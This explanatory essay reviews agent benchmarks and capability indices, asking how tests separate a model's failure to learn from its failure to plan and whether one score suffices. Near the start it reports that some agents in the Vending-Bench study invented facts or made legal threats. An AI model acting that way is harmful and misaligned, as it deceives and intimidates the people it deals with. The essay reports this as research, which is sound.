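Simulated businesses come closer to the manager's project. In Vending-Bench, by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the models in the original Vending-Bench study fell into loops of failure and rarely recovered, and that some invented facts or made legal threats. It adds that feedback in Vending-Bench comes quickly, since an agent that sets the wrong price sees sales drop the next day.

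YC-Bench makes the feedback slower. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, beginning with $200,000. It accepts contracts, assigns eight employees to them and pays salaries that rise with every completed job. About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only by their record. It can see only its last 20 turns, plus a page of notes it can write for itself.

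He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven of the models ended with less than they started with. Failure to spot the trap clients, which is mainly a failure to learn from feedback, accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

The researchers call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. In their table, the rank correlation between how often a model wrote notes and its final funds is about 0.66, but with only 12 models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Notes may not be the cause, since a more capable model may both take more notes and run the company better. Still, it is easy to see why notes would help, because without them an agent that learns in March that a client is a trap will have lost the evidence by summer.

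More memory didn't always help, though. When He and colleagues let four models see more than 20 turns, three did better with 30 than with 20, and GPT-5.4 Mini more than doubled its funds. But GPT-5.4 did worse with 30, and all four eventually did worse as the window kept growing.

Individual runs show very different causes behind similar losses:

- Gemini 3 Flash wrote almost no notes and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 jobs from trap clients and failed all of them, though it took on enough other work to make a profit.
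- Grok 4.20 noted that it had one month of money left and named a client to avoid. It then took a job from another client for whom it had never completed one successfully.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without checking them, and over the run it averaged about seven at once.

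Sonnet may have broken its own rule because the instructions that every model received also said to run several jobs at the same time when possible. If so, it made a poor choice between two conflicting rules, rather than knowing the right action and not taking it. That conflict is less of an excuse for skipping the feasibility check.

### Knowing and not doing

Simpler tasks show the same gap without conflicting instructions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A standard rule for this problem adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, with a larger bonus for options tried less often. If the gambler has tried three of five machines, the rule selects one of the other two, while a greedy gambler stays with the best of the three.

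The model had to work out the values given by the rule and then act on them. It identified the right option in 89% of its written calculations, but its actions often didn't match. The researchers therefore scored the calculations and the actions separately, because an ordinary score for total winnings can't distinguish between them.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often this happens.

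Reasoning before acting seems to reduce the gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) asked models whether a task required an outside tool and then checked whether they used one. The researchers took the percentage of cases in which a model knew but didn't act and subtracted the percentage in which it acted correctly without knowing. The difference was 42.58 points for one large Qwen model and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. Mismatches could still be common in the second model, because one that knows without acting 20% of the time and acts correctly without knowing 18% of the time would have a difference of only 2 points.

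Some evidence suggests that models can even lack access to information they contain. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. In 32% of cases, the classifier was right and the model was wrong. This resembles the "inert" maps that Lepori and colleagues found, though a classifier may extract information that does not affect the model's decisions.

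The same doubt applies to written reasons. If a model writes "avoid this client" and then accepts the client's job, the sentence may not have influenced its choice. In that case, it is misleading to say that the model knew what to do and failed to do it.

The loss caused by a gap of this kind is also hard to measure. Suppose a shop's supplier becomes unreliable without notice and the agent loses $1,000 before it changes supplier. An all-knowing reference player would have switched at once, but nobody could have known that soon, so part of the loss was unavoidable. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) addresses this by comparing agents with a statistical reference player that sees only what the agent sees. Any loss beyond that player's comes from drawing poor conclusions or failing to act on good ones, and the benchmark also checks the agent's written reasons to help tell these apart.

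### Who decides what went wrong?

Some researchers do find that planning is a main cause of failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected over 3,100 runs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer in controlled stages and sorted the failures into seven categories. As tasks grew longer, success usually held up at first and then dropped sharply, and planning errors and memory failures came to dominate.

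This is evidence against blaming every failure on slips, but it depends on labels assigned by an AI model. The researchers checked the model's labels on 40 failed runs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.84 between the model and one human expert, but only 0.61 between two human experts. If chance alone would produce agreement 30% of the time, a kappa of 0.61 means the experts agreed on about 73% of cases.

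The categories also overlap, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, a user asks an agent to change the permissions on some files but not on others, and the agent changes them all. They classify this once as a misunderstood instruction and once as a planning error. Both labels are reasonable, because the agent could have changed every file either by misreading the request or by understanding it and not working out which files to change. In another example of a planning error, an agent looking for the most popular answer on a web page forgets to sort by popularity, which could just as well be a slip.

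Labels of this kind are useful for finding out what tends to go wrong. They are much less reliable for deciding whether planning caused a particular failure, because the judge has to infer the cause from a record of what the agent did.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks, METR's time horizon, isn't designed to show why an agent fails. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

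Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is two hours, because it completes half the tasks of that length. This doesn't mean that the agent can work for two hours without failing, or that it takes two hours to do those tasks. For an 80% chance of success, a curve fitted to these results would put the limit at about half an hour.

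*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in METR's original analysis. In March METR corrected the figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so the manager's project is about ten times longer than anything METR can measure reliably.

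*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the trend as measured but contested. Researchers disagree about whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results apply to messier work outside benchmarks. The survey also separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information between sessions. The time a task takes a person doesn't directly measure any of these. Translating 100 short letters may take a person as long as tracking down one difficult software bug, but a mistake in one letter doesn't affect the next.

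A longer horizon can therefore come from very different improvements. If every failure were a random slip and the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, then by the formula above, an agent could double its horizon by halving its rate of slips. To go from 214 minutes to 16 hours, it would need to cut that rate to a bit less than a quarter of what it was, and its planning wouldn't have to improve. Better memory, quicker learning from feedback, better planning or a better harness could also lengthen the horizon. Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete.

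Two agents with the same two-hour horizon may therefore need different help. An agent that makes good plans but forgets them could finish much longer tasks if it had a place to keep notes. Notes would be little help to an agent that remembers everything but chooses an order of work that can't succeed.

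## How can a test tell a failure to learn from a failure to plan?

A tester can find out whether poor learning or poor planning is holding a system back by removing the need for one of them and seeing whether the score improves. Giving the system the rules removes the need to learn them, and setting a goal only a move or two away removes most of the need to plan.

Suppose a robot in a computer game has to fetch a parcel from a building with coloured doors. Each door opens with a key of a different colour, and a key breaks after one use. In half the games, the tester gives the robot a list of which key opens which door. In the other half, the robot has to work this out beforehand by trying keys in a practice copy of the building. The parcel is behind one door in some games and behind eight in others, and in the eight-door games, using a key too early can leave the robot stuck.

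These results are invented:

| System | Rules given, parcel near | Rules given, parcel far | Rules withheld, parcel near | Rules withheld, parcel far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 95% | 90% | 35% | 30% |
| Poor planner | 95% | 35% | 85% | 30% |

If the tester had only withheld the rules and put the parcel far away, the two systems would look identical. Giving the slow learner the rules raises its score from 30% to 90%, so its problem is learning. Giving the poor planner the rules raises its score only to 35%, so better learning would hardly help it. The poor planner does well when the parcel is near, so it can evidently learn the rules and use them for a move or two. (A long route also leaves more room for slips, so the tester should check separately that the system can follow a route somebody else has planned.)

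Dividing the score without the rules by the score with them gives a rough estimate of how often a system learns what it needs. For distant parcels, the estimate is 33% (30/90) for the slow learner and 86% (30/35) for the poor planner. It assumes that a system never succeeds without learning the rules, and that it plans equally well whether it learned the rules or was told them.

The near and distant games must use the same rules, or the distant ones will also be harder to learn. The tester also has to state the goal every time. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that planning programs usually get the goal at the start, while systems that learn from rewards get only occasional hints about it. If a tester withholds both the goal and the rules, as ARC-AGI-3 does, a low score could come from failing to work out either one.

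Bieger and colleagues also want tests to measure learning, including how fast a system learns and how much it retains, rather than performance at one moment. In the parcel game, the tester could do this by comparing scores after 10, 50 and 250 practice tries.

### Lights, software and a power grid

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models performed in four simulated environments when they were given the rules and when they were not. In one environment, the model has to switch on a set of lights, but each light responds only when certain others are in the right state. Light 2 might respond only if light 0 is on and light 1 is off, so a model that has already switched on light 1 has to switch it off again before it can switch on light 2. The rules change from task to task, and the model has 200 moves.

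In another environment, the model installs software packages until a project runs, without knowing which versions are compatible. In a third, it manages a power grid for 120 days. It has to meet demand within a budget, keep carbon emissions low and avoid sudden changes, while wind and solar output follows hidden cycles.

The table shows success rates without the rules and then with them:

| Model | Lights | Software | Power grid |
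|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% → 100% | 66% → 97% | 30% → 17% |
| GPT-5 | 28% → 100% | 63% → 97% | 23% → 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18% → 97% | 48% → 57% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% → 33% | 19% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% → 10% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 0% |

GPT-5 closely resembles the slow learner on the lights. Llama 3.1 8B looks more like the poor planner, but it may instead have been unable to use the rules. A version of the test with near goals would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

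Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is discovering how an environment works. Their conclusion is convincing for the lights environment but not for the power grid, where no model succeeded more than 20% of the time even when given the rules. Either the planning was too hard, or the models couldn't use the rules in the form they received them.

The two best models did worse on the power grid once they had the rules, which is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. Chance may be part of the reason. The scores with the rules are all multiples of 1/30, so they probably come from one attempt at each of 30 tasks. In 30 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed five times or fewer about 8% of the time. Dividing Gemini's score without the rules by its score with them would imply that it learned the rules 180% of the time, so the assumptions behind that estimate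 don't hold here.

The diagnosis can also depend on how long a model reasons. On the lights task, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% at low reasoning effort and 100% at medium effort when it was given the rules. Without the rules, it scored 8% and 17%. So at low effort it had trouble even when given the rules, while at medium effort its only remaining difficulty was learning them.

In the fourth environment, the models traded shares whose prices depended on hidden factors. Giving GPT-5 the true rules raised its average return from 17% to 132%, but a short program that only estimated the rules from past prices earned 197%. Poor planning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the best strategy looks only one day ahead. GPT-5 may have made arithmetic mistakes.

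Xu and colleagues also read 47 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed runs. They found poor exploration in 38, memory problems in 27 and poor planning in only two, with some runs having more than one problem. As an example of poor exploration, suppose light 3 can be switched on only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. If light 1 is already off, a model that switches on light 2 and then light 3 may conclude that only light 2 matters. Labelling the causes of failure this way is unreliable on its own, but here the labels agree with most of the results from when the models were given the rules.

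Making a task longer isn't enough to tell a failure to learn from a failure to plan. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 66% to 10% on a longer version of the software task, but the longer tasks were also more complex, and the model had to discover the rules in both versions. Without scores for the longer tasks with the rules given, we can't tell whether learning or planning caused the drop.

### Exploring first and answering questions later

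Another approach is to let a system explore, then test what it learned separately from what it can do with that knowledge. MicroDYN does this with people. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general procedure for this called WorldTest, and a benchmark, AutumnBench, that applies it to 43 small grid worlds.

The system starts with no goal and no reward. It can press keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and it decides when to stop. It knows which of three kinds of test will follow, but not the details:

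- **Prediction:** the system watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden, then picks from six options what is behind the hidden part at the end.
- **Noticing changes:** one of the world's rules changes while the system is acting, and the system has to say when. It gets full marks for the right step or the one before, partial credit for a later step and nothing for an earlier one.
- **Planning:** the system sees a target pattern for part of the grid and has to produce it, without being able to reset.

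Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026. The human score was 90.2%, well above an average person's score, because the researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, the highest of the original five models, and Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%.

| Model | Prediction | Noticing changes | Planning |
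|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

These figures are probably a poor guide to the best current models, which do far better than Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3.

Opus 4.6 scored higher on the planning test than on the prediction test, but that doesn't mean it plans better than it learns, because some of the planning tasks evidently take very little planning. A program that acted at random reached the goal 40% of the time when it had 1,000 steps, whereas guessing on the prediction test gives about 17%. Every model except Opus 4.6 did worse than the random program, although the models may have taken far fewer steps.

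A low planning score is also hard to interpret, because Warrier and colleagues never gave the models the rules. The prediction score can't reliably show whether a model had learned a world before it failed to plan there, because each test followed its own period of exploration and each model had only one attempt. The model may have understood the world on one occasion and not on the other. It would be better to let the model explore once, give it all three tests, and then repeat the planning test with the rules provided.

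A conventional program that was given the true rules scored below the human standard on all three tests, partly because some worlds are random and its search for plans was limited to ten moves. So even a low prediction score doesn't prove that a system failed to learn the rules.

The records of exploration are more helpful for telling the two failures apart. People often reset a world and repeated nearly the same actions, as an experimenter does to isolate the effect of one change. The similarity between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the five original models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

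Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules at least once, not far below 92.5% for people, but scored only about 26% overall. Missing evidence therefore can't fully explain its low score. A tester who records which rules a system has triggered can partly separate a failure to explore from a failure to learn from what the system saw.

### Do two planning tests agree with each other?

Kearns suggests that several imperfect tests of an ability can together give a better estimate than one. This works if the tests have different flaws. If every planning test uses coloured grids, a model that reads grids well will get an inflated score on all of them, and adding more grid tests won't help.

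In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod check to detect when scores reflect a test's format instead of the ability it is meant to measure. The tester measures at least two abilities, each in at least two formats, and compares the correlations. Scores on two planning tests in different formats should correlate more strongly than scores on a planning test and a learning test in the same format.

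Suppose a tester gives many models a learning test and a planning test in words, and another of each in grids. The table shows three invented sets of correlations:

| Pair of tests | Separate abilities | Format dominates | Everything rises together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in words, learning in grids | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Planning in words, planning in grids | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Learning and planning, both in words | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
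| Learning and planning, both in grids | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Learning in words, planning in grids | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Planning in words, learning in grids | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

In the "separate abilities" column, results agree most closely between tests of the same ability, even though those tests look different, so the labels "learning" and "planning" seem justified. In the next column, the tests mostly measure how well a model handles words or grids. In the last column, the tests don't distinguish learning from planning in these models, which could be because planning comes with learning or only because the models come from different years.

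Two planning tests that measure exactly the same ability can still correlate weakly if their scores are noisy. If only half of the variation in each test's scores reflects real differences between models, the correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.5. The tester can find out how noisy a test is by running it twice on the same models.

The check also needs many models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.13 to 0.92. With 50, the range is still 0.52 to 0.82. Comparing performance with and without the rules avoids this problem because it can diagnose a single system.

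AutumnBench offers a rough illustration, though all its tests use grids. Its tests of prediction and of noticing changes both depend heavily on having learned the rules, while its planning test also requires choosing actions. Across the six models, prediction scores correlate more strongly with planning scores (a rank correlation of about 0.87) than with scores for noticing changes (0.32). Six models are far too few to settle anything, but averaging the two learning tests and calling the result "learning" would be unwise.

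### What can spoil the comparison?

A model that has seen a puzzle in training may already know the rules the tester is trying to withhold. It will then look like a fast learner and, if it also remembers the solution, like a good planner. Fourteen of the AutumnBench worlds resemble board or puzzle games that a model may recognise, including Nim.

Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by generating the rules for the lights at random and shuffling the lights' numbers. Warrier and colleagues keep some problems private. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check, and anyone who tests a company's model on the private problems has to trust the company not to keep them. New problems also require recruiting people again to get new human scores.

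Random rules don't protect a test against a developer who trains a model on similar puzzles, as some may have done for ARC. The model will then know what kinds of rules to expect, and its score when it isn't told the rules will rise even if it's no better at learning anything else.

A tester can detect the effect of practice by keeping a whole type of game hidden. If people find two types equally easy, but a model scores 85% on the published type and 40% on the hidden one, much of its 85% probably comes from practice. But the tester has to invent a new type of game, measure its difficulty on people, and replace it once developers know what it looks like.

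Differences in the harness can look like differences in the ability to learn or to plan, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. In the software task, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 66% of the time when given its last 200 turns and 77% when given only the last 100. On a subset of AutumnBench problems, Claude 4 Sonnet's score ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the wording of the instructions.

Even when both conditions use the same harness, it can favour the model that is given the rules. Xu and colleagues kept each model's actions and the results but dropped its earlier reasoning. A model that isn't given the rules might therefore work one out, lose it and have to work it out again. If every prompt in the other condition repeats the rules, the model doesn't have to remember them, let alone learn them. Letting the model without the rules keep notes on those it has found would make the comparison fairer.

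Repeating the test with more than one harness and several wordings of the instructions is an obvious precaution, but the number of runs grows quickly. Two rule conditions, two distances, two harnesses and three wordings make 24 versions of each task. With 30 tasks and four attempts at each version, one model needs 2,880 runs, and a single run of the lights task can take 200 moves.

Finally, a tester can give a model the rules in a form it can't use and then mistake its failure for poor planning. Lepori and colleagues found the opposite problem in some models, which could use a map written into the prompt but not one they had learned. The power grid's rules may have been hard to use because they describe cycles in numbers, and a model has to turn those numbers into a decision each day.

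A few one-step questions can reveal this problem. Before the parcel game, for example, the tester could ask which door the red key opens. If the model gets such questions wrong, the tester can rewrite the rules as plain sentences, a table or a working simulation. But some of these forms reduce the planning a model has to do. With a simulation, a model can try hundreds of routes and keep one that works. The tester therefore has to give every model the same form, or a higher score may only mean that one model had more help.

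## Should general capability be reported as one number?

A tester who has measured learning and planning separately can publish both scores or combine them into one. A single score is easier to remember and to put in a headline, and it is the better measure for some purposes.

### What a single index is good for

An index such as Epoch's can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if they were never given the same test, and it works even though most models have no scores on many of the tests. It also shows whether progress is speeding up overall, which is hard to tell from ten separate scores for every model because progress may be speeding up in mathematics and slowing down in vision.

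Combining scores into an index doesn't require assuming that a single ability lies behind them all. A statistics office can publish one inflation rate while rents rise and televisions get cheaper, without claiming that a single underlying factor drives both prices.

But the statistics office can weight each price by how much households spend on the item. There is no shopping basket for intelligence, so anyone who averages learning and planning has to decide how much each one matters. Suppose System A scores 80 for learning and 50 for planning, while System B scores 60 and 75:

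| Weight on learning | Weight on planning | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 62 | 69 |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 67.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 68 | 66 |

System B leads if the two abilities count equally, and System A leads if learning counts for 60%.

If one system is better than another at everything, the weights in an index don't affect their ranking. This is usually true of models released several years apart, so an index works well for long-run trends. It is much less helpful for choosing between two good models from the same month, which probably have different strengths.

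### Can all intelligent systems be ranked?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any choice of weights for different types of task is arbitrary. They imagine someone who lists every type of task, weights each one, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could always choose different weights that are about as plausible and get a very different result.

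They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's definition. Legg and Hutter turn theirs into a single number by giving simple environments more weight. So people can agree on what general intelligence is and still disagree about whether one number can measure it.

Some of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two views that they think AI researchers often hold without saying so. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to the setting in which it developed, and that no common scale covers them.

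Pluralists cite the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has gone and in which direction. In a forest this method would work badly, and remembering landmarks would work much better. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees one problem here, because an ant and a person have different bodies, needs and surroundings.

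Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and we learn very little by calling a species intelligent. Realists need a common scale, but nobody has found one that doesn't depend on somebody's choice of weights.

This dispute matters less for commercial language models than for ants, because the models take the same tests and do similar work. It can still affect how people interpret a score. If a model learns well but plans badly, a realist will tend to expect more data or a larger model to fix the problem, while a pluralist is more likely to think that planning needs a different design.

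In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject generality as a goal, arguing that even people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, they argue, seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, and ordinary computers play far better. They still want a simple measure, and propose how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They say that defining intelligence by learning provides this clear measure, while defining it by doing tasks requires an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

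A tester would still have to decide which new tasks to use. One system might learn card games in an hour and bookkeeping in a month, and another the reverse. Speed of adaptation is also a measure of learning, and a fast learner may still be a poor planner. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building systems with world models partly because these help with planning, but their measure wouldn't necessarily reveal poor planning.

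Another objection, from the ADeLe Team, who have developed a rival way of scoring models, is statistical and doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between models' scores. Suppose no current model could remember on Tuesday what it learned on Monday. Every model would score 0 on a test of this ability, so factor analysis would miss it, even though the manager with the month-long project would care about it a great deal. It would also miss an ability that every model had.

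### Three kinds of profile

A profile reports several abilities separately. Three recent ones are the framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a set of ability scales published in *Nature* in April 2026, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They treat learning and planning quite differently:

| Profile | Where learning goes | Where planning goes | What a score means |
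|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's faculties | A faculty of its own | One of six executive functions | The percentage of adults the system outperforms |
| The *Nature* ability scales | One scale, shared with forming concepts and abstraction | No scale | The level of difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Mainly memory storage and on-the-spot reasoning | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Points out of 100, where 100 matches a well-educated adult |

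Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those people it beats. They suggest that a system scoring above 50% on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, while one scoring below 50% on any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some.

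Such a profile could still hide a weakness in planning. Planning is one of six abilities grouped under executive functions, which also include holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks. Suppose a system outperforms 10% of people at planning and 70% at each of the other five. A plain average would put its executive functions at 60%. Burnell and colleagues mention item response theory as an alternative to a plain average, but a reader who cares about planning needs the planning score itself.

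*A Definition of AGI* divides ability into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. This gap is easy to overlook in the total. A system with full marks in every area except long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it couldn't retain anything new from one day to the next.

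### How the ability scales work

The *Nature* scales first appeared in a 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The preprint rates the questions in a test before it rates the models. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, kinds of knowledge such as natural science, and two other sources of difficulty. Each question gets a rating on each scale, from 0 if it doesn't need the ability to 5 or more. A puzzle about what someone wrongly believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with numbers.

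The researchers described every level, with three examples of each, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, they asked five people to rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

They then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided the question isn't harder in some other respect. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If the researchers had added many copies of the hardest questions, its percentage would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3.

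This is the main advantage over an ordinary percentage, which depends on how many hard questions the test contains. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, which has the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out that the radar charts developers publish usually show percentages, even when the label says "capabilities". If such a chart gives a model 70% for reasoning and 50% for planning, the reasoning test may just have been easier.

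The ratings can also explain failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, and improving the third won't help.

To predict successes and failures, the researchers trained a simple program for each model using only the ratings. They measured its accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. If you pick one question the model got right and one it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. These are the averages, with more weight on the stronger models:

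| What the program had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks it had never seen | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks it had never seen | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unseen ones. Training it took 300 hours for each model, compared with four seconds for the program that used the ratings.

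Microsoft's article about the project, *ADeLe*, gives a more impressive figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.85, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

The results are good evidence that several scales predict success better than one overall percentage, which gives the same prediction for every question. They are weaker evidence about current models and long tasks. The models date from early 2025 or before. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, already got 84% of the questions right, and on unseen benchmarks the prediction program lost the most accuracy for models that reason before they answer. The questions are all text, and few involve acting and responding to the result.

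The scales also can't show whether models that learn well also plan well, because none of them measures planning. The closest is volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need for a task, but ten simple sums take longer than one and need no more planning. Learning is also hard to isolate, because questions that required a lot of learning and abstraction also tended to require logical reasoning and critical thinking. A model could therefore get a good learning score partly by being good at logic.

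A planning scale would still be useful because it could resolve some apparent contradictions. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) reports that researchers who disagree about whether AI can reason have often used tests of very different difficulty. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one. Claims about whether language models can plan may conflict for the same reason, since one researcher might test a model with five blocks and another with several hundred.

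### Two systems with an average of 60

Suppose a balanced system scores 60 for learning and 60 for planning, and a lopsided one scores 95 and 25. If we treat each score as the chance that the ability is good enough for a given task, and assume that the two chances are independent, we get:

| | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 60% | 95% |
| Planning | 60% | 25% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
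| Success if the task needs both | 36% | 24% |
| Success if either is enough | 84% | 96% |

The balanced system is better at a task that needs both abilities, such as taking over an unfamiliar project and scheduling the work. The lopsided system is better when either ability is enough, as in a game that a player can win by learning the opponent's habits or by planning several moves ahead. The two systems have the same average, so it doesn't show which is better at either task. A formula that lowers the score for imbalance would rank them wrongly for the game.

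An average can also mislead a developer about what to improve. Adding five points to either of the lopsided system's scores would raise its average by the same amount. But adding them to its planning score would increase its success on tasks that need both abilities from about 24% to 29%, while adding them to its learning score, bringing it to 100, would increase that success only to 25%.

It is less certain whether real tasks behave like the "needs both" row. The best support comes from Huang and colleagues' study of planning, where a formula that multiplied two abilities predicted held-out answers slightly better than one that added them. But both abilities were parts of planning, and the models were small. Other researchers tried a multiplying formula on the four-ability version of Epoch's index, and the result was inconclusive.

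The two results may differ because Huang and colleagues gave all their models the same questions, while most of the four-ability study's table was empty. Testing whether abilities multiply or add requires systems that are much stronger at one ability than the other, and tasks that need both. A sparse table can easily miss such cases. The inconclusive result therefore gives little reason to think that strong learning makes up for weak planning. But neither study multiplied learning by planning, so the 36% and 24% are illustrations rather than forecasts.

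An average score can hide important differences even within a single ability. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems can have the same mean score while one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They want testers to show how success falls as tasks get harder. To summarize this, they suggest a measure of generality, Γ = 1/S, where S is how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. A system gets a high score if it succeeds consistently up to a certain difficulty and fails consistently beyond it.

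The curve is a good idea, but Γ is a strange replacement for an average. A system that can do every task up to difficulty 1 and none harder has a Γ of about 3.5. Raising that limit to difficulty 2 lowers Γ to about 1.2, even though the system can then do more tasks. Γ measures how predictable a system is, so readers would also need to know how difficult a task it can manage.

Dhar and colleagues also claim that ARC puzzle scores don't predict practical usefulness well, because models that do better on ARC don't always do better on several ordinary language tasks or on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. People can prefer an answer for its style, so this is weak evidence about how models perform on long projects, but it is another reason not to use a learning score as a measure of general capability.

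### What official bodies ask for

European law covers both doing tasks and learning them. The EU's AI Act, in a passage that Zhou and colleagues quote, defines a general-purpose model partly by what it can already do, as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a designation that brings extra duties for the developer. The list includes how well the model can adapt to learn new, distinct tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use, but it doesn't mention planning by name.

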